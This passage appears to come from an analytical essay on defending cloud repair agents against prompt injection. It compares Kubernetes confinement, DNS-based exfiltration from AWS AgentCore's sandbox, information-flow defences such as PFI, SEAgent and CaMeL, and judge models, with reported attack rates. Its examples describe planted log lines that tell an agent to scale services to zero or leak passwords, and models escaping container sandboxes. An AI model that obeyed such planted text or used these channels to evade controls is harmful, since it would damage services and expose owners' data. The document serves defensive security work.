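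Researchers could measure whether the model could be the main control. They would need to run current models in working cloud pipelines, against an attacker that practises on those same models and their classifiers, and count how many pipelines the attacker breaches as the attempts rise from tens to thousands. If the number levelled off near zero, an owner could reasonably give the agent a fairly broad role. If it kept rising, the owner would have to assume that someone will eventually control the agent. The researchers would also have to count the legitimate repairs the agent completes, because a model that refuses most requests would do well on the first measure.

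## The case for confining the agent from outside

In his October 2026 design for agents on Kubernetes, probably the fullest statement of this view, Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker will take control of the agent by injection and can then choose every tool it calls and every argument it passes. He counts a control only if it still works under those conditions. He calls defences inside the model "hygiene" and relies on none of them. He does trust Kubernetes's own control software, the underlying operating system, the policy software and the service that issues identities, so a flaw in any of these could undo the design.

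The paper is a design study. It reports no measurements of attack success, delay or cost, and no trial by hired attackers. The evidence on individual barriers comes from other work and is mixed.

Practitioners have reached similar conclusions from watching attacks. After defeating Claude Code's auto mode, Rehberger argued that unattended coding agents should run in a sandbox with restricted outgoing traffic and no cloud credentials, and Willison (2026) agreed. In one of Rehberger's tests, auto mode let malware start and then blocked Claude's command to stop it.

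### Separate roles that mostly read

The first step in the design is to give each agent its own role. Cornelißen made the same point about AgentCore, where a separate role would have prevented the stolen credentials from giving access to every other agent in the region. The link between an agent and its role also needs protection. On managed Kubernetes services, a setting can tie a Kubernetes identity to a cloud role, and an agent that can edit that setting could give itself a role with more permissions. Podala Narasimha therefore leaves these links to the platform team.

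Separate roles stop damage from spreading, but an attacker can still do everything the hijacked agent's role allows. The role should therefore be read-only by default and cover a single namespace, a named section of a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines run as one). It should exclude four permissions that each lead directly to privilege escalation: reading stored secrets, running commands inside other programs' containers, issuing identity tokens and editing the permission rules.

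A read-only agent can't break a service, but it can leak what it reads, and logs often contain keys and customer details. In the design, the tools that fetch logs remove both before the agent sees the logs.

### Rules on the content of a change

An agent that repairs services must be able to make changes. Admission rules can limit the size of those changes, which Kubernetes roles can't. Every change to a cluster goes through a central program, the API server, which can check it against these rules before accepting it.

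Podala Narasimha's example rule lets agents change the number of running copies of a service, but not to zero. It also rejects deletions and any change in the namespaces that hold the agents or Kubernetes's own software. Because the API server enforces the rule, an attacker can't avoid it by stealing the agent's token and calling the server directly.

The rule blocks only what its author thought of. It would allow the agent to cut the payment application from twenty copies to one, although the last copy would probably fail under the load. It would also allow the agent to raise the number to ten thousand. Upper and lower limits would prevent both, but someone has to choose them for each service and keep them up to date.

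The example also applies only to identities in the agents' own namespace, but in the full design, changes reach the API server from tool servers in another namespace. The design's list of components requires the rule to cover those identities too. An owner who copied the example without adding them would have a rule that never applied to the changes it was meant to check.

### A sandbox with nothing to steal

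Agents often write short scripts to diagnose a fault, and an attacker who controls the agent also controls those scripts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends running such code with a restricted view of the files, limited network access and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. Podala Narasimha's sandbox follows this closely, with no identity token, no outgoing network access and a lifetime of one session. A monitor ends any process that tries to open the location where a token would normally be stored.

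The missing token matters because an attacker doesn't need to break out of a sandbox that contains the role's credentials, as BeyondTrust's attacks on AgentCore showed.

Isolation can still fail. An ordinary container shares its machine's kernel (the core of the operating system) with every other container there, so one kernel flaw may let code escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that leading models could escape container sandboxes that had plausible weaknesses, and it cites British government advice to use virtual machines as a minimum. The Kubernetes design puts a second kernel between the code and the machine, using either gVisor, which imitates a kernel in software, or Kata Containers, which gives each workload a small virtual machine. Google's managed Kubernetes service offers gVisor ready-made, and Microsoft's offers Kata Containers.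 A company using Amazon's service has to install and patch one of them itself.

Even a plain container can limit harm whatever the model does, which refusal training cannot. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between agents, considered an agent whose tools all ran in a container. Malicious file changes never reached the host machine because the container kept them inside and discarded them when the session ended. This protection covers only what goes through the container. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* warns that a helper tool outside the sandbox, or one unfiltered channel, is enough to defeat it.

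### Data that left through name lookups

The code interpreters in AWS's AgentCore offered a "Sandbox" network mode, which AWS advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that code inside could still look up domain names through DNS, the system that translates them into numeric addresses. A lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner, so the lookup can carry data out and the reply can carry commands in. BeyondTrust used this to control an interpreter remotely and copy out files that the interpreter's role could read.

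BeyondTrust reported the problem to AWS on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS released a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November. On 23 December it said it would change its description of the mode instead. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the leak on 15 April. Customers relied for more than seven months on a barrier that AWS knew was incomplete, and for much of that time AWS's description of the mode gave them no reason to suspect this.

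Unit 42 found the same leak independently and reported it in November 2025. It points out that people who trust the word "sandbox" often attach powerful roles that they would never give to an interpreter with internet access. A faulty barrier can therefore leave an owner worse off than an obviously open network would. This mistake was easy to make in AgentCore because an interpreter could use a role meant for another part of the platform, such as one allowed to fetch secrets.

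While the leak was open, AWS advised customers who wanted full isolation to use a private network that they configured themselves. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested both sandbox mode and a private network on 26 April. Sandbox mode now blocked lookups of outside names. The private network had no route to the internet, so connections to outside sites failed, but lookups of outside names still worked. When Gebala added a DNS firewall that permitted lookups only of AWS's own names and ran the same code again, the outside lookups failed and the permitted ones still worked.

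That is good evidence that the filter works, though it comes from one account in one region. Gebala tested only whether lookups succeeded and did not send any data through them.

Network restrictions have other gaps. AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as having "limited external network access", because it can reach Amazon's storage service, S3. According to Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, by design this includes storage belonging to outsiders, so it can be used to send data out. A DNS firewall doesn't stop a program from connecting directly to a numeric address, as AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for coding agents, acknowledges.

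The Kubernetes design blocks all outgoing traffic from agents except DNS lookups and connections to the tool gateway and the model provider's address. But its published example lets the agent look up any name, which could reopen the kind of leak that AWS spent months closing. Allowing lookups of only the few names the agent needs would fix this. The connection to the model provider has to stay open, so the provider receives whatever the agent reads.

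### A gateway between the agent and the keys

In this design, the agent has no direct route to the API server. It sends each tool call to a gateway, which identifies the agent and whom it is acting for, then decides whether to forward the call. The tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and never include them in their responses.

An attacker can't persuade an agent to reveal a key it has never held. The theft from METR began with that kind of persuasion. But the agent's own cloud role still lets it call the model. Unless the company also put the model behind the gateway, someone who took over the agent could run the model at the owner's expense, at least until the temporary credentials expired.

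The gateway also records a fingerprint of each tool's description when an administrator approves it. If the description later changes, the gateway cuts off that tool's server until someone reviews it. This catches malicious changes to a description, but not tools that mislead the agent through their answers, as those in Zhou and colleagues' experiment did.

Podala Narasimha sorts tools by what they can do. An agent may read freely within its namespace, and it may propose changes as pull requests, which a person reviews before they take effect. A direct change to a production service waits at the gateway until a person approves it. The approval covers only that exact call and expires, so an attacker can't reuse it for another call.

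This design makes the gateway and the tool servers the most valuable targets in the cluster, so a company that adopts it has to secure them at least as carefully as it would have secured the agent.

### Spotting a role outside its usual work

If credentials leak anyway, their use may show up in the logs. Elastic, which makes log-search software, publishes a rule for detecting this, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime*. AgentCore roles normally call only a few AWS services, for running models, operating agents, keeping logs and fetching container images. The rule raises an alert the first time such a role successfully calls any other service. Elastic advises investigators to check whether the call came from an outside network and, if it did, to end the role's sessions, replace any secrets connected to it and review everything it has done since. The alert can be a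 false alarm, because a developer who gives an agent a new job will also set it off.

The rule looks for calls to unfamiliar services and, despite its title, doesn't test where a call came from. This leaves a large gap. Unit 42's chain of downloading another agent's image and then reading its memory used only services that the rule treats as normal. The rule would also miss a thief who used the role to run models. It recognises roles by the names AgentCore usually gives them, so an owner who names roles differently has to adjust it.

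A sudden run of refused calls at the gateway also suggests that someone is steering the agent. Podala Narasimha recommends having one rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity and cuts off its network access.

### The Rule of Two

The barriers described so far each restrict one permission, but the danger often comes from combining them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) observes that an attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison does not trust filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security.

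Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this into a design rule and widened it beyond theft. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

A session ends when the agent starts again with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties within one session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check must validate them.

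An agent that repairs a public website needs all three, since it reads logs containing strangers' text, has access to production systems and changes them. Meta's closest example is an agent that writes and runs code across a company's internal systems. That agent may keep its access and make changes if developers filter what it reads by author. Such filtering could work for code written by employees, but it would not work for web logs, where a stranger's request may be the evidence the agent needs. Meta says that background processes fit the rule poorly if a human approver would be disruptive or ineffective.

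Another option is to split the work into stages. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for agents' code, notes that a legitimate step often needs all three properties, so confining a single process can't separate them. It recommends using one stage to read untrusted content without a network connection and another that has the connection but never sees the content. The Kubernetes design similarly uses a reader agent to summarise logs and a planner agent to act on the summaries.

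Separating the reader from the planner makes it harder for a planted instruction to reach the planner. But a false diagnosis like those in Pasquini and colleagues' attack can still get through, and the planner may then reasonably propose the repair the attacker wants. The risk grows if the harness gives the reader's summary the same authority as a user's message.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison also objects that Meta's diagram of the rule marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. An agent with both can do damage even without private data. For example, if it reads strangers' bug reports and can rent test machines, a stranger could run up the bill. Willison concedes that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

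### The shop's repair agent before and after

This example tests the whole approach on the shop's own repair agent, which runs on Kubernetes, first with broad access that is quick to set up and then with the restrictions described above.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Shared with other agents, covers the whole cluster | Its own, covers the payment namespace |
| Reading | All logs, settings and stored secrets | Payment logs, with keys and personal data removed |
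| Changes | Any service, including deletion | Pull requests; restarts and resizing with approval; no deletion or scaling to zero |
| Its own scripts | Run beside the role's credentials | Run in a sandbox without credentials or network |
| Outgoing traffic | The whole internet | The gateway and the model provider, with lookups for those names only |
| Keys for other services | In the agent's settings | With the tool servers |
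| Untrusted text | Read by the agent that makes changes | Read by a separate agent that only summarises |

An attacker plants a log line with an instruction to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero, and the agent follows it. If the agent is unconfined, checkout goes down, and the attacker can also have the agent delete other services, read the database password and send customers' records anywhere on the internet.

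Once the agent is confined, the gateway refuses the request, and if someone has misconfigured the gateway, the API server refuses it. Podala Narasimha counts these as two of three independent barriers against this attack. The third is that the reader passes log text to the planner as quoted data, but by his own standard that is hygiene, because a model may still follow instructions in quoted text. The other two are real barriers, but they may not be fully independent, because the same team will probably write both sets of rules and may well forget the same case in both.

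An attacker can still use the agent to write a false account of the incident, propose a change with a subtle flaw, or request a harmful restart with a plausible reason. If outsiders can read the repository that receives the agent's pull requests, a pull request could also publish whatever the agent found in the logs. These harms are smaller than losing the database, and most of them require a person to make a mistake first.

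### A measured test of the barriers

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a related design on a computer rather than a cloud cluster. A policy gate checks each action the agent proposes, a separate program carries out the approved ones inside an operating-system sandbox, and an auditor reviews the record. Jing assumed a hostile agent and wrote 313 test cases, including disguised forbidden actions, files altered after approval and deliberate faults.

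Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7% of the time with every barrier in place. With only the sandbox removed, the rate was 30.8%, so the sandbox stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other barriers. The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks, a serious drawback for an agent that is supposed to repair a shop at night.

The 7.7% figure comes partly from a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks on the real sandbox, 7.6% succeeded, but the results for individual attacks often differed from the model's predictions. The similar overall rates are therefore weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than they appear.

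Jing also gave three language models a written instruction to require approval for dangerous actions, then had them judge 150 of the cases five times each. They let through 94.7% of the disguised attacks. This shows that an instruction is a poor substitute for a barrier. The result is weaker evidence about refusal training, because the models were judging proposed actions rather than resisting planted text.

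The tests exposed four mistakes in Jing's own software, none of which had come up when the design was reviewed on paper. One early version approved a description of an action without checking the file that would run, so an attacker could swap the file after approval. The Kubernetes design has been reviewed on paper but not tested.

### Harm within the permissions

Critics can object that even if every barrier works, an agent may do serious harm using only actions it is allowed to take. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions someone has authorised. Podala Narasimha accepts the point, writing that policy can forbid known bad arguments but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

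In his example, which involves no attacker, an agent keeps restarting a service whose real problem is a faulty database, and each restart makes the outage worse. He considers runaway loops like this the most likely harm.

His reply is that confinement limits the damage from a wrong decision without requiring the model to be right. A pull request leaves a history, and the team can reverse it. A person must approve any disruptive change. After several failed repairs to the same service, a circuit breaker stops the agent and hands the incident to an engineer, regardless of the agent's assessment of its next attempt.

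I find this convincing for mistakes that the owner can notice and undo, but much less convincing for others. Nobody can undo a leak, or a flawed change that an attacker has already exploited. The approver often depends on the agent's own account of the fault, which an attacker may have planted. An engineer who approves forty restarts a week will probably not examine each one closely.

Tighter barriers also make the agent less useful. Blocking outgoing traffic breaks tools that fetch documentation, approvals delay repairs, and summaries leave out details the planner may need. Podala Narasimha would at first let agents in production only read and propose actions, then allow them one more type of action at a time as evidence accumulates. He would gather that evidence by planting injections in a test cluster and switching off the barriers one by one to see whether each stops the harm without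 the others.

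## The case for checking each action against policy and the origin of its data

An agent can make the same call in response to an engineer's request or to a log line written by a stranger, and a role or an admission rule has to allow the call in both cases or refuse it in both.

Some researchers therefore propose that a program outside the model record where each piece of data came from and use that record to decide whether to allow each action. The general method is called information-flow control. It resembles an older protection in ordinary computers, which mark parts of memory as data so that the processor won't run them as code.

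For example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why checkout is failing and email a summary to the team. A visitor has planted an instruction in the error log to read the database password and email it to an outside address. The agent's role permits both actions. Filtering the log may not help, because none of the commercial filters tested in *LogJack* (2026) detected instructions formatted as log entries.

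### Two agents and a set of references

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, divide the work between two agents. The trusted agent has full permissions but reads only the user's request and data from sources the owner trusts. The untrusted agent reads everything else and has few permissions or none.

When a tool returns untrusted text, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) stores it and gives the trusted agent a reference, such as "#DATA0". The trusted agent can use the reference in a later tool call, and PFI substitutes the real text only when the call runs. To learn something from the text, the trusted agent sends the untrusted agent a question and a format for the answer. The answer comes back as another reference.

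In the example, the trusted agent fetches the log, receives a reference and asks the untrusted agent for the likely cause. The untrusted agent reads the stranger's line and may well obey it, but the theft fails because the agent has no permission to read the password or send email.

The untrusted agent's answer could still contain something harmful, such as a phishing link, so PFI also checks where references go. It alerts the user when untrusted data is about to enter an operation that the untrusted agent could not perform. It raises another kind of alert when the trusted agent is about to follow untrusted text as instructions, such as an installation guide from the web. Each alert shows the text, its source and its destination. The engineer would get an alert before the summary went to the team, even if the summary was accurate.

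Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and chat, and on 19 file-handling tasks, 14 of which they wrote. Some attacks contained instructions, and others contained only false data. With GPT-4o and no protection, attacks compromised 81% of the AgentDojo tasks and all of the file tasks. With PFI, no attacks succeeded against GPT-4o or three other models.

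That zero depends on the researchers' choice to count an attack as blocked whenever PFI raised an alert, although a real user might have approved the action. Their version of an older design, f-secure, shows how much such approval matters. It works like PFI but has no alerts and cannot follow untrusted text even with approval. It safely completed 40% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with PFI's 62%, and 11% of file tasks, compared with 68%.

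PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task, while an agent that asked before every tool call would have raised 4.1. Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged operation, even if the data is harmless.

PFI also used 91% more tokens on AgentDojo and about three and a half times as many on the file tasks. The agent completed fewer tasks as well. Of the 108 failures that the researchers examined, 76% happened because the models mishandled the references or asked the untrusted agent poor questions. All four models date from 2024, so current ones might do better. Kim and colleagues suggest training models to use references.

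### A graph of information flow

Ji and colleagues' SEAgent lets an agent read untrusted text but checks how information could have reached each tool call. SEAgent keeps a graph with a node for every user, agent, tool call and database involved in a request, and an arrow for every transfer of information between them.

Each tool has five labels, which record whether it acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its output is trusted or "unfiltered"; and whether that output is personal. Before a tool call runs, SEAgent compares the graph and the labels with its rules, starting with the most specific. If a rule matches, SEAgent refuses the call, allows it or asks the user, depending on the rule. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead. This is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system enforces the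 rules regardless of what the agent decides.

One rule from Ji and colleagues' tests refuses any moderately or highly sensitive write or execute operation if unfiltered external data appears earlier in the path. In the example, the path runs from the log tool through the agent to the email tool, so SEAgent refuses to send the password. The rule would not stop the agent from reading the password first, because it doesn't cover reading. It works only if someone has labelled the log tool as external and unfiltered, which is easy to overlook when the logs belong to the company. It would also block the legitimate summary, because that email follows the same path.

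Rules can match paths that pass through several agents, so they also cover confused deputy attacks. In Ji and colleagues' example, a user installs a web-browsing agent from an unverified source, and it asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is allowed to open the door, but SEAgent blocks the request because the path begins with an unfiltered agent. The same method could trace a repair agent's deletion of a service back to the log that a diagnosis agent had read. The researchers found no large test of such attacks, so they support this part of the design with a worked example.

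On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, another simulated test, they succeeded between 7% and 80% of the time against an unprotected agent, depending on the attack, and never against SEAgent.

Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different test, API-Bank. SEAgent made about as many correct tool calls as the unprotected agent and raised only two false alarms. In both cases, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, although the public can edit it.

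The researchers used different tasks to measure useful work and blocked attacks, so it is unclear how much useful work SEAgent would allow in the setting where it blocked every attack. In a further test with several agents, SEAgent used 32% to 39% fewer tokens, mainly because it carried less history from one request to the next. But the researchers had switched off the rules for that test, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate. Checking the rules takes only a few milliseconds.

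### A program written before the data arrives

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on Willison's idea of separating a privileged model from a quarantined one. The privileged model reads only the user's request and trusted information, such as tool descriptions, and writes a short program that sets out every step (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). An interpreter then runs the program. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and supplies values to the program.

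For the engineer's request, the program would fetch the log, have the quarantined model summarise it and email the summary to the team. No step reads the password. The program was complete before the log arrived, so the stranger's line can't add such a step and can only change the summary. Untrusted data may also determine which branch of the program runs, but the privileged model has already written every branch.

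An agent that plans the right steps can still do harm if one of them uses a false value. In a scenario from Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked a CaMeL agent to let his daughter in, using the identity number in a recent message. CaMeL planned the steps correctly, but text added to the message replaced her number with the attacker's, and the agent gave the attacker access.

As a second protection against such attacks, CaMeL's interpreter tracks which data each value depends on and checks a policy before each tool call. For example, a policy could prevent the agent from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The door is harder to protect because the homeowner wanted the number to come from the message, so a policy that blocked any number from a message would also keep out the daughter.

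The planner's other input is the tool descriptions, which may come from an outsider's tool server. *SPA* (2026) describes a related system, ACE, that hides the names and descriptions of installed tools from the planner. The planner specifies the kind of tool it needs, and a later stage finds an installed tool that matches.

Peters-Gill et al. tested whether CaMeL still works when agents call one another. They set up a database agent, a coordinating agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. The coordinator correctly treated a record from the database as untrusted, but then put a summary of it into a request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. As a result, an instruction hidden in the database made the notification agent email job applicants' details to an outsider. He et al. exploited the same weakness in coding agents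 by getting a main agent to pass an attacker's text to a sub-agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that, under a mild assumption about what users can request, any such group of two or more agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the values.

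On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Passing untrusted text between agents therefore caused few breaches in this test, although an attack designed to exploit this succeeded. The agents ran without data policies, so these figures measure only the protection from fixing the program in advance. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

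### A second model as judge

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read untrusted text and propose actions freely. A second model, the visor, judges each proposed tool call without reading that text. The visor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a cleaned history that lists earlier calls with a short summary or status for each.

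The visor first checks whether the tool suits the agent's job. It then checks whether the call serves the user's request and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. If the call fails a check, the visor reports the problem and the agent gets one more attempt. AgentVisor runs the revised call without checking it again, although the agent is supposed to write it from the cleaned history rather than the raw text.

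In the example, the agent might obey the log line and propose reading the password. The visor should reject the call because an email about a checkout fault doesn't require a password. But this depends on the visor's judgement. If the fault involved the database login, a visor that hadn't read the log might accept the same call.

AgentVisor's reported results compare well with those of PFI and SEAgent:

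| System | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected | Usefulness, unprotected | Usefulness, protected | Time compared with unprotected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFI, AgentDojo | 81.4% | 0% | 81.4% of tasks | 61.9% of tasks | 1.6 times |
| PFI, file tasks | 100% | 0% | 89.5% of tasks | 68.4% of tasks | 3.1 times |
| SEAgent, attacks on AgentDojo, usefulness on API-Bank | 39.1% | 0% | 73.0% of tool calls correct | 68.3% of tool calls correct | 1.6 to 3.2 times |
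| AgentVisor, AgentDojo, most successful attack | 45.1% | 0.7% | 85.0% of tasks | 85.0% of tasks | 1.4 times |

The SEAgent row includes its memory component, which brings relevant history into later requests. Without that component, SEAgent took about as long as the unprotected agent. The attack rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different attacks and models, and Kim and colleagues counted a task as compromised if any attack on it succeeded. AgentDojo missed most of the attacks that worked in Isbarov and colleagues' live tests.

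Much of AgentVisor's usefulness comes from letting the agent try again after a blocked call. Under indirect attack, agents completed 67% of their tasks with the retry and 13% without it. PFI and SEAgent might also benefit from telling the agent why they refused an action.

PFI and CaMeL keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the steps, so their main protection doesn't depend on any model recognising an attack. AgentVisor gives up this advantage by relying on a model's judgement. Ying and colleagues tried telling the visor to ignore its security check, and the attack failed every time. But their attacks were written by hand rather than optimised against the visor, and Nasr and colleagues' work suggests that optimised attacks are much harder to stop.

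### When the log determines the repair

Now suppose the engineer asks the agent to fix checkout, not just explain the fault. The agent should restart the service if it has run out of memory, restore the previous release if the latest one is faulty, or put back a network route if one is missing. The evidence for the fault is in the log, and some of the log's text comes from strangers.

PFI's trusted agent has only a reference to the diagnosis and cannot read its contents, so it must ask permission to treat the diagnosis as an instruction before it can choose a repair. A careful engineer could approve the right repair, but if nobody answers, checkout stays down.

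If the labels are correct, SEAgent, with the rules from its tests, would refuse all three repairs once the agent had read the log, because each is a sensitive operation that follows unfiltered external data. The owner could have SEAgent ask a person instead, or could label the log as trusted. Trusting the log would allow the repairs but would also let the stranger's instructions through.

CaMeL can do better when the possible causes are known. Its program can contain a branch for each of the three repairs, and the quarantined model can report which cause fits the log. The log can't add a fourth repair, such as deleting the service, but it can cause the program to take the wrong branch. The program also has no branch for a cause nobody anticipated.

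AgentVisor is the most flexible of the four. If the agent proposes restoring an old release, the visor will probably accept it as a reasonable way to fix checkout. But the false diagnosis in Pasquini and colleagues' study led to this kind of repair, and the visor can't assess the evidence because it hasn't read the log.

Better records would at least help engineers find a mistaken diagnosis afterwards. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that divides diagnosis into four stages and records each one, so an engineer can identify the stage that failed, correct it and rerun the work from there.

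### The cost of fixing the plan

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that existing tests hide this problem. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan, even if that would make the agent useless for other work.

Li and colleagues' own test has 60 tasks, including managing code repositories on GitHub. Every task requires the agent to replan and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in. An agent needs an average of about seven steps per task, twice as many as on AgentDojo. CaMeL and two other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks under these conditions. Li and colleagues conclude that almost all ten defences they tested either let too many attacks through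 or blocked too much legitimate work.

CaMeL's approach also needs a clear list of possible actions before the agent starts work. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied it only in simple settings with few, well-defined actions. On a website, the meaning of a click depends on the current page, and some buttons appear only after earlier steps. A cloud service with named operations suits the method better, but which operation to call may still depend on what the agent finds.

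Planners that don't have access to the security policy often waste effort on actions it will reject. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, a planner that is given the policy and looks for a way to finish the task without breaking it. On the AgentDojo and WASP benchmarks, Prudentia completed more tasks and needed less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies but planned without them. This should help when a safe route exists, such as sending a summary to an approved address. It helps less when every possible repair depends on a log from an untrusted source.

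### Labels that spread too far or not far enough

A model can combine everything it has read into one answer, so nobody can tell exactly which source influenced which word. As a precaution, PFI gives the untrusted agent's answer the labels of everything that agent read. Over a long task, more and more data may be labeled untrusted, until almost every useful action needs approval.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its own tracker, NeuroTaint, with FIDES, an earlier system that tracks labels. In 140 cases where no untrusted data flowed into the action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. NeuroTaint did worse in 14 cases with several sources or overlapping topics, wrongly flagging all of them, while FIDES flagged nine. These results come from NeuroTaint's developers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

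SEAgent limits the spread by clearing its graph and the agents' context after each request. If a user searches the web and later asks for a photo, the search doesn't make the second request look suspicious. When the agent needs something from an earlier request, SEAgent's memory retrieves it with a record of its origin. If a long repair is handled as one request, nothing is cleared until the repair ends.

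Tracking can also miss data that influenced a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes such a gap in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets "restart" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the log contains the word "memory". If the word is absent, the change never runs and CaMeL adds no label, although the final "no" also depended on the log. FIDES has an option that lets values with only a few possible options, such as yes or no, pass a policy because they carry little information. Its developers left this option off in their tests. For an operations agent, a single false "yes" could be enough to restart a healthy service.

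*AGATE* (2026), which checks both the authorisation for an action and the origin of its content, found that such checks worked poorly when an agent rewrote a value or had a good reason to reuse outside content. For example, paraphrasing a stranger's text may hide where it came from, and an agent that properly quotes an error message in a ticket may appear to be passing on an attack.

### False data that carries no instruction

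An attacker can manipulate an agent without getting it to mistake data for an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) observes that an agent has to read data to make decisions, so false data can steer those decisions directly. It proposes that an agent's choice should depend only on the parts of untrusted data that matter to the task.

This would rule out a log line that tells the agent to send a password, but not a false statement that the latest release is faulty, because the agent needs to know whether the release works. To reject the statement, the agent would have to check it against evidence an attacker couldn't alter, such as the provider's record of deployments or a test of the release.

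Kim and colleagues included false data in their tests and rely on the user to judge it when PFI raises an alert. They concede that users may lack the expertise or approve everything for convenience. Still, the alert shows the original text and where it came from. An engineer who can see that a proposed rollback is based on one line from an unknown visitor is more likely to refuse it than one who has only the agent's summary.

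## The case for limiting the agent to the requester's authority

PFI and CaMeL treat the user's request as trusted and guard against threats in whatever else the agent reads. They offer little protection when the request itself is dangerous. If a junior developer asks the shop's repair agent to restart the production database, the request contains no outsider's text, and the agent's role permits the restart.

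Some security specialists see this as a problem of identity. Companies often run one agent under a broad service account (an identity for a program rather than a person) and let many employees use it. An article by Wing Security on The Hacker News describes John, who has just joined a marketing company and has deliberately limited access to customer data. He asks the shared agent to analyse why customers leave, and its answer includes details about individual customers that he could not have looked up himself. Nobody has misconfigured anything or broken a policy. The log records only the agent's access, so an investigator would have no reason to look at John. The article doesn't name the marketing company or estimate how often this happens, and Wing sells software for finding such gaps.

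### Permissions that both hold

The proposed remedy is for each service to allow an action only if both the agent and the person who made the request have permission to take it. To apply this rule, the service has to be able to identify that person.

Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account with a token instead of the person's password. An authorization server issues the token, which can carry a scope, a list of what its holder may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. The program sends the authorization server the user's token and, optionally, a second token that identifies whoever will act for the user.

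In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway makes this exchange and receives a narrower token that names the developer as the person represented and the agent as the one acting. The tool servers then allow only actions that both the developer and the agent are permitted to take.

| Permission | Developer (*U*) | Agent (*A*) | Agent acting for the developer (*U* ∩ *A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read payment logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
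| Restart the test service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the shop's website | Yes | No | No |
| Restart the production database | No | Yes | No |
| Change network routes | No | Yes | No |

When the agent is limited to the requester's authority, it can't restart the production database for a requester who isn't allowed to restart it herself. It also can't edit the website for her, although she can, because nobody gave a repair agent that permission. A narrowly scoped token limits the agent further. If the token covers only reading logs, the agent can't restart the test service, even if both it and the requester have permission to.

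The intersection rule is Podala Narasimha's and isn't part of the standard. Jones and colleagues only suggest restricting the scope and leave the authorization server to decide how much to grant. A company could therefore adopt token exchange and still issue tokens that let an agent do everything its user can. The exchange also doesn't link the new token's validity to the old one's, so if the shop dismisses the developer and cancels her token, the agent's token may keep working until it expires.

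### Acting as someone else in Kubernetes

Kubernetes can apply a user's permissions to an agent's request without exchanging tokens. A program with permission to impersonate a user sends the request under its own credentials and adds the user's name in a header. The API server then checks whether that user may make the request and records both the program and the user in its audit log.

Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* explains that under the older form of this permission, a program that may impersonate an administrator can do whatever the administrator can, anywhere in the cluster. Constrained impersonation, a newer beta feature that version 1.36 turns on by default, requires a separate permission for each kind of action the program takes as someone else. The user must also have permission for the action, so the result is an intersection like the one above.

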